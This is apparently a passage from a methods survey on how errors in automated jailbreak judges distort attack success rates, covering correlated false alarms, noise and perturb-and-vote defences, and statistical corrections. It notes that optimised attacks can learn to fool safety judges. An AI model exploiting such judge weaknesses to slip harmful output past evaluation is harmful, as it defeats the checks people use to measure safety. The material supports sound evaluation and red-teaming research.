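Many tests count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. If 22% of flagged outputs are truly harmful, one flagged output is weak evidence of success. If a request has N flagged outputs and the judge's errors on them are independent, the probability that at least one is harmful is

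1 − 0.78ᴺ.

The figure is 71% for five flagged outputs and 92% for ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

But outputs for the same request are often similar, so the judge may make the same mistake on all of them. In the extreme case, the flagged outputs are all harmful for 22% of requests and all harmless for the other 78%. The probability that the attack really succeeded is then 22%, even when ten outputs are flagged. A person can check by reading the ten outputs, without assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

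False alarms also accumulate as an attacker keeps trying. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one output in 1,000. After 10,000 independent tries, the judge will almost certainly have flagged at least one output. If the test counts any flagged output as a successful attack, it would report a success rate of nearly 100% when the true rate is zero.

In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N, which makes many randomly altered attempts, had the highest success rate of any attack. After they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction treats each success as if it depended on one flagged output, so it can lower the rate too much when a request has several.

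### How judge error distorts tests of noise defences

A defence that adds noise to a prompt or to a model's activations often changes how the model writes. If this makes harmful answers harder to recognize, a useless defence can look effective. If it produces strange but harmless answers that the judge flags, a good defence can look useless. The formula for the measured rate shows how large these effects could be:

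| Case | True success rate | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |
| Useless defence, harmful answers harder to recognize | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Good defence, strange harmless answers | 10% | 90% | 30% | 36% |

These numbers are invented, but both kinds of error are plausible. A judge that searches for refusal phrases will count broken text as a successful attack, as happened with some of the looped language models under noise. Schwinn and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suspect judges would do even worse on Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to write incoherent text when it receives an unsafe request.

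A low attack success rate can also hide damage to ordinary use. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that defences applied to a model's early layers brought the attack success rate to 0%, but the model produced garbled text. A check that counts refusals of harmless requests would miss this, because garbled text contains no refusal. *AnchorRep* therefore also measures the share of garbled answers to 1,320 harmless prompts.

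Some perturb-and-vote defences contain a judge, which can also distort test results if the tester scores answers with the same judge. When SmoothLLM's vote comes out safe, it returns an answer that its judge considers harmless. The same judge will then always score that answer as safe, even if it is harmful. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, prevents this by banning submitted attacks and defences from using its scoring judge, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

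An attack that optimizes a judge's score can learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated attackers often raise the score without achieving their goal, and they advise testers to look at what the attacks actually do.

Comparisons can be informative even when absolute rates are unreliable. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, a 2026 paper on image-based defences, used four judges to score the same stored responses. The absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four, but all four sets of scores showed that adding a decoy image made the defence significantly more effective. This agreement is reassuring, although judges that share a bias could all be wrong about a defence that changes the style of the answers.

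### Correcting attack success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 outputs, of which about 45% were harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply the following success rates for the same outputs:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured success rate | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
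| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, which brings the HarmBench judge's result close to the true rate. It doesn't correct for harmful outputs that the judge missed, so it barely changes the results for the two Qwen models. The Qwen models and Phi are small general-purpose models whose instructions Gao didn't tune, so stronger judges may miss far fewer harmful outputs.

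A fuller correction solves the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula that uses judge error rates estimated from human-labelled outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method requires a judge that does better than guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. For example, if TPR is 55% and FPR is 45%, an increase in the measured rate from 47% to 49% raises the corrected rate from 20% to 40%.

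The judge's error rates must also be measured on the system under test. In the invented example of the useless defence, correcting the measured 23% with the defended model's error rates recovers the true success rate of 40%. Using the undefended model's error rates would give 21%, and the defence would still seem to nearly halve the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report judge performance separately for each system and attack method.

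People need to check some unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones to estimate how many harmful outputs a judge misses. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and 400 of those are harmful. If 2% of the 9,500 unflagged outputs are also harmful, the judge has missed 190, or about a third of all the harmful outputs. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged outputs is enough to estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points, but it reveals none of these misses.

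*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) checks the HarmBench judge for both false positives and false negatives, using its authors' own labels for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged outputs from each of ten experiments, three of them with defended models. The judge classified 82% of these outputs correctly. Its accuracy on typical outputs may be higher, because four of the experiments were included specifically because their automatic labels were questionable.

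Other recent papers vary in how carefully they check the judge. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares its judge with human labels of refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, and corrects its average success rates for the judge's precision. The separate category for incoherent text would be especially useful in tests of noise defences. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that it had not yet checked either of its two judges against human labels, and that it chose its rule for counting an answer as harmful after seeing the main judge's results.
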